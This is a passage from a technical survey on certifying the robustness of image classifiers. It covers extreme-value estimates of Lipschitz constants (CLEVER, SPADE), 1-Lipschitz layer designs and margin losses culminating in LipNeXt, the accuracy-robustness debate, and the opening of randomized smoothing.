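Smooth networks have the opposite difficulty. Suppose the gradient norm has one smooth peak inside a ball in $d$ dimensions. The norm is within $t$ of its maximum only in a region whose width is proportional to $\sqrt t$ in every direction, so a sampled point lands there with probability proportional to $t^{d/2}$. The reverse Weibull shape parameter is therefore $c = d/2$, which is $1{,}536$ for a CIFAR-10 image. A single parameter $\xi$ describes all three extreme-value families. It is negative for the reverse Weibull family, where $\xi = -1/c$, zero for the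 Gumbel family and positive for the Fréchet family. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\xi \approx -0.00065$, which is close to the Gumbel value of zero.

Distinguishing this value of $\xi$ from zero, the value for a distribution without an end-point, would take an unrealistically large sample. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of a closely related estimator of $\xi$ as $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$. For $n = 500$ this is 0.045, about 70 times the value to be detected. $\xi$ is easier to estimate if the gradient norm varies in only a few directions, but the user has to establish that separately.

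An extreme-value estimate can be wrong even when the fit passes a goodness-of-fit test. Zhou studied the most toxic outputs of language models and estimated $\xi$ for one model with and without noise added to its inputs. With 100 extreme values in each condition, the two estimates differed by 0.28, and both fits passed the test. With 15 times as many prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. CLEVER uses different data, but its goodness-of-fit test can also pass a fit whose estimate is inaccurate.

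In other applications, the fitted distribution often has no finite end-point. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) found a finite upper limit in only 62 of 80 scenarios. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) studies errors that typically do have a finite maximum, but finds that the classical estimators often fail to return a negative $\xi$, and derives a new estimator that does. CLEVER fits only the reverse Weibull family, so it never tests whether $\xi$ is negative. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) handles this better. It fits the general family first, accepts a finite maximum only if $\xi$ is negative, and then also applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

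The choice of radius $R$ matters as much as the fit. A small ball caps the score, but a large one may include steep regions that no small perturbation can reach. If the score is far below $R$, a smaller ball is worth trying, as long as its radius stays above the new score.

Estimates at several radii can also be checked against each other. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so its Lipschitz constant cannot be lower. If the fitted end-point falls as $R$ grows, at least one of the fits is wrong.

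### Later uses, and what one of them proves

Robotics researchers have continued to use these estimates in motion planning, where part of the system may be unknown. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) estimates several constants this way. It notes that deterministic methods could bound all of them except the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the learned model and the real system, whose equations are unknown. Sampling is easier to justify for that constant than for an image classifier whose weights are all known.

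In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) apply extreme value theory to distances instead of gradients. Their method, SPADE, lets a classifier abstain on adversarial examples and on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. It measures distances in the network's latent space, where each image is represented by the numbers that an inner layer computes for it. For each class, SPADE fits an extreme-value model to the unusually large distances between a training image and its neighbours of the same class. The classifier abstains if a new input is further from its predicted class than a threshold $t$ taken from that model.

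The theorem concerns a training image of class $c$ that an attacker changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so that the network answers $c'$. Assume that the map into latent space has Lipschitz constant at most $K$. Let $s$ be the latent distance that separates images of the two classes with probability $1 - \tau$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \tau$, either the classifier abstains or

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{s - t}{K}.$$

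The proof is a triangle inequality. If the classifier does not abstain, the altered image lies within $t$ of a training image of class $c'$. It also lies within $K\varepsilon$ of the original. The two training images are at least $s$ apart, so $s \le K\varepsilon + t$. (The paper prints the threshold of class $c$ in this formula, but its abstention rule uses that of the predicted class $c'$.)

This guarantee is much narrower than the title suggests. It covers altered training images, but a deployed classifier receives new images. It also assumes that the extreme-value models are exact, although Atienza and colleagues fit them to data. The probability refers to samples from the data distribution, so it's unclear how much protection it implies against an attacker who picks the most vulnerable image.

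The guarantee also needs a bound on $K$, and the main paper gives no value. SPADE scales latent vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart and the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/K$. If the best available bound on $K$ were a million, the theorem would cover only changes below 0.000002. For out-of-distribution inputs, the guarantee holds largely by definition, because the paper defines such inputs as those that are extreme under its fitted models.

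The experiments used one-step gradient attacks with sizes from 0.001 to 0.004 (about a quarter of a brightness step to one step). When set to catch 95% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, SPADE also rejected 54% of genuine images. A simpler detector based on the distance to the nearest neighbours did about equally well. None of the reported attacks was designed to evade SPADE.

### When to compute a CLEVER score, and how to report it

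Luo and colleagues still present CLEVER in 2026 as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an open-source library with functions for both the targeted and untargeted scores. The score is worth computing for a large network that its designers can inspect but cannot usefully bound, and a low score can be a reason to try stronger attacks. For a small network, or one that can still be retrained, it is better to work on a guaranteed upper bound.

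Sampling alone, without extreme value theory, can estimate how often random noise changes the answer. If 512,000 random points in a ball all receive the original answer, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 6 in a million points in the ball would receive a different one. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, distinguish this kind of claim, which limits the share of adversarial points, from a certificate, which rules them out.

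Anyone who publishes a CLEVER score should make its possible failures visible.

| What to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The norm, $R$, the number and size of batches, and the numerical precision | The conditions needed to repeat the estimate |
| Any non-differentiable steps and their substitutes | Whether the score describes the whole model |
| The share of zero gradients and the number of distinct batch maxima | Masking and degenerate fits |
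| The largest sampled gradient norm, next to the fitted end-point | How far the fit extrapolates beyond the data |
| The sign of $\xi$ in the general fit, and an interval for the end-point | Whether the data indicate an upper limit at all |
| Scores at several radii and with more batches | Estimates that contradict each other or have not settled |
| The share of images with a known adversarial example closer than the score, including examples from gradient-free attacks | Scores that are certainly wrong |

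The check with more batches would have given reason to doubt the scores of at least one network in the original paper. Weng and colleagues found that the number of batches mattered for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose average $\ell_2$ scores were too high for all three kinds of target.

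## Building and training networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Anyone training a network can fix its Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it afterwards. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, then by the product bound, so does the whole network, and the certified $\ell_2$ radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes every linear layer 1-Lipschitz, but it can make the network's output change far too little as its input changes. Suppose one layer multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.5, the next layer swaps these factors, and the layers keep alternating. Each pair of layers halves both directions, so twenty layers shrink every signal by a factor of about 1,000. The product bound is still 1, but the true constant is about 0.001, so the margins and certificates are tiny.

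The layers should therefore also preserve length. A square matrix $W$ preserves the length of every vector exactly when it is orthogonal, meaning that $W^\top W = I$, or equivalently that all its singular values are 1. Products of orthogonal matrices are orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for a stack of these layers at any depth, and only the activations between them can make it loose.

### Penalizing departures from orthogonality

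Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. For every weight matrix, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with $\beta$ and the step size both equal to 1/2, is an established algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. The step turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

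The classification loss also changes the weights during training, so they end up only close to orthogonal. This isn't enough for a certificate, because the spectral norms multiply across layers, and thirty layers with a norm of 1.01 each give a product of 1.35. The designer must still bound the actual norms after training and divide by the product of the bounds.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any weights

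A parameterization removes this step by using a fixed formula that turns any matrix $\theta$ into a 1-Lipschitz layer, so training can adjust $\theta$ without constraints. In the table, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix whose $i$-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $\theta^\top\theta$.

| Layer | Formula | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | $W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ | orthogonal |
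| Skew-symmetric exponential | $W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \cdots$ | orthogonal |
| AOL (almost orthogonal layer) | $W = \theta D^{-1/2}$ | spectral norm at most 1 |
| SLL (a residual layer) | $f(x) = x - 2\,\theta D^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(\theta^\top x + b)$ | 1-Lipschitz |

The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. In two dimensions, its diagonal entries are zero and its off-diagonal entries are $-a$ and $a$. The exponential is a rotation by $a$ radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by $2\arctan a$ in the opposite direction. With $a = 1$, the exponential rotates by about 57° and the Cayley transform by 90°.

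AOL instead rescales the columns of $\theta$ to give $\theta D^{-1/2}$. The diagonal matrix $D$ is chosen so that each diagonal entry of $D - \theta^\top\theta$ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which guarantees that no eigenvalue of $D - \theta^\top\theta$ is negative. So $\|\theta v\|_2^2 \le v^\top D v$ for every $v$, and substituting $D^{-1/2}v$ for $v$ shows that $\theta D^{-1/2}$ never lengthens a vector. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, $\theta D^{-1/2}$ is exactly orthogonal. Otherwise it shortens some vectors. For $\theta$ with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the singular values of $\theta D^{-1/2}$ are 1 and 0.41.

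SLL builds on the same bound. Between two inputs that differ by $\Delta$, each ReLU has an average slope between 0 and 1. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the outputs differ by

$$\left(I - 2\,\theta D^{-1} S\, \theta^\top\right)\Delta.$$

The AOL bound ensures that the matrix $\theta D^{-1} S\,\theta^\top$ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1 and cannot lengthen $\Delta$. The minus sign and the repeated $\theta$ lower the Lipschitz bound to 1, from $1 + L_h$ for an ordinary residual layer $x + h(x)$.

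Making a convolution orthogonal takes more work. A Fourier transform turns a convolution on an image whose edges wrap around into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. The Cayley layer uses this fact, so it needs a transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. SOC, the convolutional version of the exponential, avoids the transforms but keeps only the first few terms of the series, so its Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

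In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a layer whose weight matrix, $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, is computed without a truncated approximation. The layer reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. One layer can produce only reflections, but two in a row can produce a rotation. Because $V$ can be narrow, the layer needs less memory than competing layers.

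Other methods constrain several layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, for example, projects a semidefinite condition onto small random subspaces to limit the computation needed for training.

### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

The constraint can also go into the optimizer. The network starts with orthogonal matrices, and every training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. An ordinary step $W - \eta G$, where $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the step size, would leave this set, just as a straight step leaves a circle. The optimizer therefore computes the skew-symmetric matrix

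$$S = \tfrac12\left(W^\top G - G^\top W\right)$$

and replaces $W$ with $W\exp(-\eta S)$. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new $W$ is too. In two dimensions the step simply changes the angle of a rotation.

The network itself then contains only ordinary matrix multiplications, with no formula to evaluate in every forward and backward pass. But the matrix exponential takes a lot of computation for large matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution filters. LipNeXt, the largest network of this kind, avoids both problems.

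### Why these networks sort instead of using ReLUs

A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but small changes to a negative input have no effect on its output. If half the units in a layer are inactive, a gradient in a random direction loses half its squared length in that layer. Ten such layers would shorten the gradient by a factor of 32. Training could keep the important units active on all inputs, but those units would then be linear.

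Requiring every layer to have norm 1 can make certificates smaller than necessary. For example, the absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$, and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. If both layers are scaled to norm 1, the network computes $|x|/2$, and its certificates are half as large as the true Lipschitz constant of $|x|$ would allow.

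In 2019, Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides the units into small groups and sorts the values in each. With groups of two, it is usually called MaxMin. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the norm of the gradient. A MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ using two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$.

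A residual connection can also remove the ReLU's zero slope on negative inputs. With one input, $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the SLL layer computes $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at $x = 0$.

### Can these networks represent every 1-Lipschitz function?

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although Brau and colleagues note that the proof is for $\ell_\infty$ and does not carry over to $\ell_2$ immediately. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, obtained two results for ReLU networks in $\ell_2$. They use residual layers of the form

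$$x - \tau W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \|W\|_2 \le 1, \quad 0 \le \tau \le 2.$$

Their first theorem shows that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily closely on a bounded, closed set of inputs, if width and depth may grow. The theorem covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but it doesn't limit the linear map that feeds the input into the residual layers. In practice, designers limit the linear map's norm to at most 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not show that the resulting networks can approximate all such functions. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that residual connections are sufficient for expressiveness, but the theorem does not establish this for networks as people usually build them.

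The second theorem covers networks with explicit constraints on every part and only $d + 3$ units per layer for $d$ inputs. It relies on the fact that any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input through every layer and uses the three extra units for a running minimum, the next linear function and the largest minimum so far. Each layer performs one comparison, so a more complicated function needs more layers of the same width.

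Both results guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for networks with a single output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that an approximating network exists, but its Lipschitz constant may exceed 1. A classifier could use a separate network for each class, but it would then have to divide its margins by 2 instead of $\sqrt2$. None of these theorems shows that training will find the right weights.

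### Losses that enlarge margins

A 1-Lipschitz network gives useful certificates only if its margins are large, so the training loss has to reward them. The simplest choice is a hinge loss. For an image with margin $M$ in favour of the correct class, and a target radius $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\; \sqrt2\,\varepsilon - M\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the required margin is 0.2. An image with margin 0.15 contributes a loss of 0.05, and an image with margin 0.2 or more contributes no loss.

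Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Tsuzuku and colleagues adapted it to margins, and Prach and Lampert added a temperature:

$$-t\,\log p_y, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, $m$ is the offset and $t$ the temperature. The offset lowers the correct class's score before the comparison, typically by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so the image counts as correct only if it would be certified at $\varepsilon$. The temperature determines how large a margin must be before training puts little effort into increasing it. With two classes, no offset and a margin of 0.5, the correct class's probability is 0.993 at $t = 0.1$ but only 0.62 at $t = 1$. Training at the higher temperature therefore keeps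 increasing margins that are already large, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which applies Lipschitz networks to labelling every pixel of an image, explicitly uses the temperature to control this trade-off.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proposed GloRo, which makes the certificate part of the classifier. A GloRo network has ordinary layers whose norms it multiplies together during training. It also has one extra class, written $\bot$, with the score

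$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\left(f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\right),$$

where $j$ is the predicted class and $K_{ji}$ bounds the cross-Lipschitz constant of classes $j$ and $i$. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to class $j$, after a change of size $\varepsilon$. If $\bot$ wins, the network abstains. If it loses, the answer is certified at $\varepsilon$, assuming that the bounds are correct (researchers later found flaws in GloRo's published certifier). Training uses a standard loss and never labels an image $\bot$, so the network can reduce its loss both by enlarging margins and by lowering its own Lipschitz bound.

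Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, made two changes to GloRo to scale it to ImageNet. One was a new network, LiResNet, which replaces the usual residual layer with $x + \text{Conv}(x)$, where Conv is a single convolution, and applies the activation after the sum. The sum is also a convolution, so power iteration can find its norm directly. For a usual residual layer $x + h(x)$, the bound is $1 + L_h$, where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$. This bound is tight only if $h$ preserves the direction it stretches most, which is unlikely in high dimension.

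Their other change is the EMMA loss. GloRo's extra class depends only on the closest rival, and with many classes the closest rival keeps changing. In the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), more than 30% of images from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next. For CIFAR-10 the share was about 10%. EMMA raises every rival score at once:

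$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x) + \varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \min\left(\varepsilon,\; \max\left(0,\, \frac{f_y(x) - f_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\right)\right).$$

For the correct class itself, $\varepsilon_i$ is zero. For a rival, it is the radius already certified against that rival, up to the target $\varepsilon$. A rival that is too close therefore rises exactly level with the correct class, and a more distant one rises by the full $\varepsilon K_{yi}$. In an example with $\varepsilon K = 0.2$ for every pair of classes, the scores are:

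| | Correct class | Rival A | Rival B | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |
| GloRo | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| EMMA | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | – |

GloRo asks for more than the network can currently certify, while EMMA raises its demand as the margin grows.

Lai and colleagues instead give less weight to images that already have a large margin. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the offset cross-entropy by $(1 - p_y)^\beta$, which approaches zero as the predicted probability $p_y$ of the correct class approaches one. They argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant is limited in what it can fit, so it cannot give every training image a large margin. But the theorem they use to support this only bounds the training loss from below by the error on new images minus a measure of the network's complexity, which implies almost nothing for a network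 with few errors.

The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for every margin, and 0.284 with annealing. On ImageNet, switching LiResNet to the annealed loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 36/255, and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, making these networks larger brought little benefit. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest earlier network in their ImageNet comparison. They dropped convolutions, and they avoided attention, the mechanism used in transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

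To move information between neighbouring positions in the image, LipNeXt shifts one sixteenth of its channels up by one position, and one sixteenth each down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place. Values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves length exactly.

The paper motivates this choice with a theorem that a convolution that treats each channel separately, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. The printed proof treats an inequality as an equality, and the claim is false for filters as wide as the image. For example, the filter $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ preserves length on a ring of three pixels. The claim is true for filters less than half as wide as the image,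 which includes the usual $3 \times 3$ filters on all but the smallest images. If such a filter has two or more nonzero weights, some two shifted copies of it have an inner product equal to the product of the outermost two weights. This product is nonzero, so the copies are not perpendicular and the convolution's matrix is not orthogonal.

A LipNeXt block takes an input $X$ with $C$ channels at every position and performs four steps:

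1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shift, and multiply by $R^\top$, so that different blocks shift different mixtures of channels.
3. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix $M$ and add a bias.
4. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

The absolute value preserves gradient length, and together with suitable rotations it can reproduce MaxMin. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz, and passes the results to a linear classifier.

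On CIFAR-10 the shift matters far more than the other choices. A 256-million-parameter LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255. This fell to 53.6% without any shift and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because no channel then preserved the original positions. Replacing the absolute values with MaxMin lowered the accuracy by half a percentage point.

The optimizer keeps $R$ and $M$ orthogonal with the update $W\exp(-\eta S)$. Large networks train with small steps, so the exponent $B = -\eta S$ is small and a few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough. When the Frobenius norm of $B$ is below 0.05, the optimizer uses $I + B + \tfrac12 B^2$. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives $I + \tfrac14 B^4$ instead of $I$, so one step lengthens a vector by at most two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so the optimizer replaces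 each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Every few steps it also moves back half the distance it has recently covered, which makes training more stable. Omitting either correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under a point.

The next table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. BRONet is the network Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give certified accuracy.

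| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
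| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL is still the best at 108/255, although it classifies the fewest unaltered images correctly. The networks used different losses, so the table does not isolate the effect of the layers.

For ImageNet, the 2026 paper trains a separate LipNeXt model for each test radius, with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times that radius. In each pair of numbers, the first is accuracy on unaltered images and the second is certified accuracy.

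| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, but the only earlier network in that column is about 40 times smaller. At 36/255, the biggest LipNeXt certifies half a point more than an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with two million generated images. LipNeXt's advantage in ordinary accuracy is larger, at almost five points.

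The larger LipNeXt took 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 for BRONet and 5.3 for the small LiResNet. LipNeXt's efficiency comes partly from training in a 16-bit number format. LiResNet's calculations occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software doesn't handle efficiently at low precision.

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth on 400 of the ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The second doubling of width helped as much as the first. Adding layers stopped helping much sooner. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

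### More training images

Training on images generated by a diffusion model improves certified accuracy considerably. The certificates remain valid whatever the training data, because they depend only on the network's weights and the image being certified. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 percentage points on CIFAR-10 across four architectures. The gains were largest for networks that did much better on their training images than on new ones. Generated images mostly closed this gap, and one million closed it about as well as ten million.

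Later networks gained more from generated images. Training with four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255, and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. The choice of layer makes much less difference. When Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of layer in the same network with the same generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports a similar pattern for changes made one at a time to LiResNet. Eight extra dense layers added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, a better way of using generated images added 2.5, and two changes to how the network keeps layers orthogonal added 1.1 each.

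On ImageNet, adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 3.1 points. ImageNet already has more than a million training images, so a shortage of data was probably less of a limitation.

Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Generated images have added less per doubling. BRONet's training set grew from 50,000 images to about four million, which is more than six doublings. At Prach and Lampert's rate, that would have added over 30 points, but BRONet gained fewer than 8 at radius 36/255. Once a network does equally well on training images and unseen ones, it has to fit the training set better to improve, and that may take a larger network. LipNeXt's results are consistent with this. Enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters lowered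 its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it trained without extra images, but with generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% at radius 36/255.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The two large LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have the same size and design, but the one trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the one trained for a radius of 36/255 classifies 57.0% correctly. Ordinary networks exceed 80%. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

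Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that Lipschitz bounds had serious limitations as a defence. One of their concerns, as Leino and colleagues summarize it, is that the computed bound on the global constant may be too loose to certify an image even when the true constant is small enough. For example, the ReLU network for $|x|$ has a true constant of 1 but a product bound of 2. The objection is correct, but it applies to particular networks and bounding methods. It does not show that functions with small Lipschitz constants classify badly, and sorting activations remove the problem for $|x|$.

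Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the data leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust, because images of different classes in standard datasets lie far apart compared with the perturbations that researchers study. Suppose that every image of class $A$ is at least $2r$ away from every image of class $B$. Let $d_A(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of class $A$, define $d_B(x)$ likewise, and take

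$$g(x) = \tfrac12\left(d_B(x) - d_A(x)\right).$$

Moving $x$ by some distance changes $d_A$ and $d_B$ by at most that distance each, so $g$ is 1-Lipschitz. At an image of class $A$, $d_A$ is zero and $d_B$ is at least $2r$, so $g$ is at least $r$, and by the same argument $g$ is at most $-r$ at an image of class $B$. The sign of $g$ therefore classifies all these images correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

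Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to defend global constants. They prove that if local constants certify some finite set of images at radius $\varepsilon$, another classifier exists that classifies those images the same way and certifies them all with its global constant. This makes Hein and Andriushchenko's objection that a global constant depends on the steepest part of the function much weaker, because a network can be trained to be equally steep everywhere.

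These arguments establish that no conflict exists on a given set of well-separated images. But $g$ is a nearest-neighbour rule, which needs the label of every image it certifies, and such rules do poorly on new photographs. The arguments do not establish that a network can learn an equally smooth function that also classifies new images well, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find one.

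Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, concerns the number of parameters. For a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, it states that

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The law assumes inputs of length about 1 that are spread out in a suitable sense, labels that contain some noise, weights of limited size, and a network that fits the labels more closely than the noise would allow without memorizing. About $n$ parameters can be enough to memorize $n$ labels, but doing it with a constant near 1 takes about $nd$. Hu and colleagues summarize this as needing $d$ times as many parameters for a smooth decision boundary, and took it as a reason to build larger networks.

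For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 150 million, and the larger LipNeXt networks have more parameters than that. For ImageNet at the usual resolution, $nd$ is about 190 billion, almost 100 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. These figures are only a rough guide, because of the hidden factors and because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters may still not be robust. It does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise in its labels.

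The three positions are compatible, since a loose bound can reduce accuracy below what the data would allow, and a small network can lack the parameters to use a tight bound. On ImageNet, wider LipNeXt networks had higher accuracy on both unaltered images and certified accuracy, which supports the view that network size accounts for part of the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points.

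## Certifying an existing model by adding random noise

LipNeXt and the other networks with a known Lipschitz constant need training from scratch. Randomized smoothing provides a Lipschitz guarantee for an existing model of any architecture, without changing its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to the result of this vote, while the original model, run once on the image without noise, is as easy to fool as before.

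Several researchers had used noisy votes as a defence before anyone proved a guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first one with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest radius that can be certified from the vote probabilities.

### Why the smoothed score is Lipschitz

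Let $a_c(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer at $x$ is class $c$, and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is the probability of that answer under noise,

$$p_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[a_c(x + \sigma Z)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. Let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ in $\ell_2$, for any base classifier.

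The proof starts with $\sigma = 1$ and a direction $u$ of length 1. The slope of the smoothed score in that direction is

$$u \cdot \nabla p_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[a_c(x+Z)\,(u \cdot Z)\right].$$

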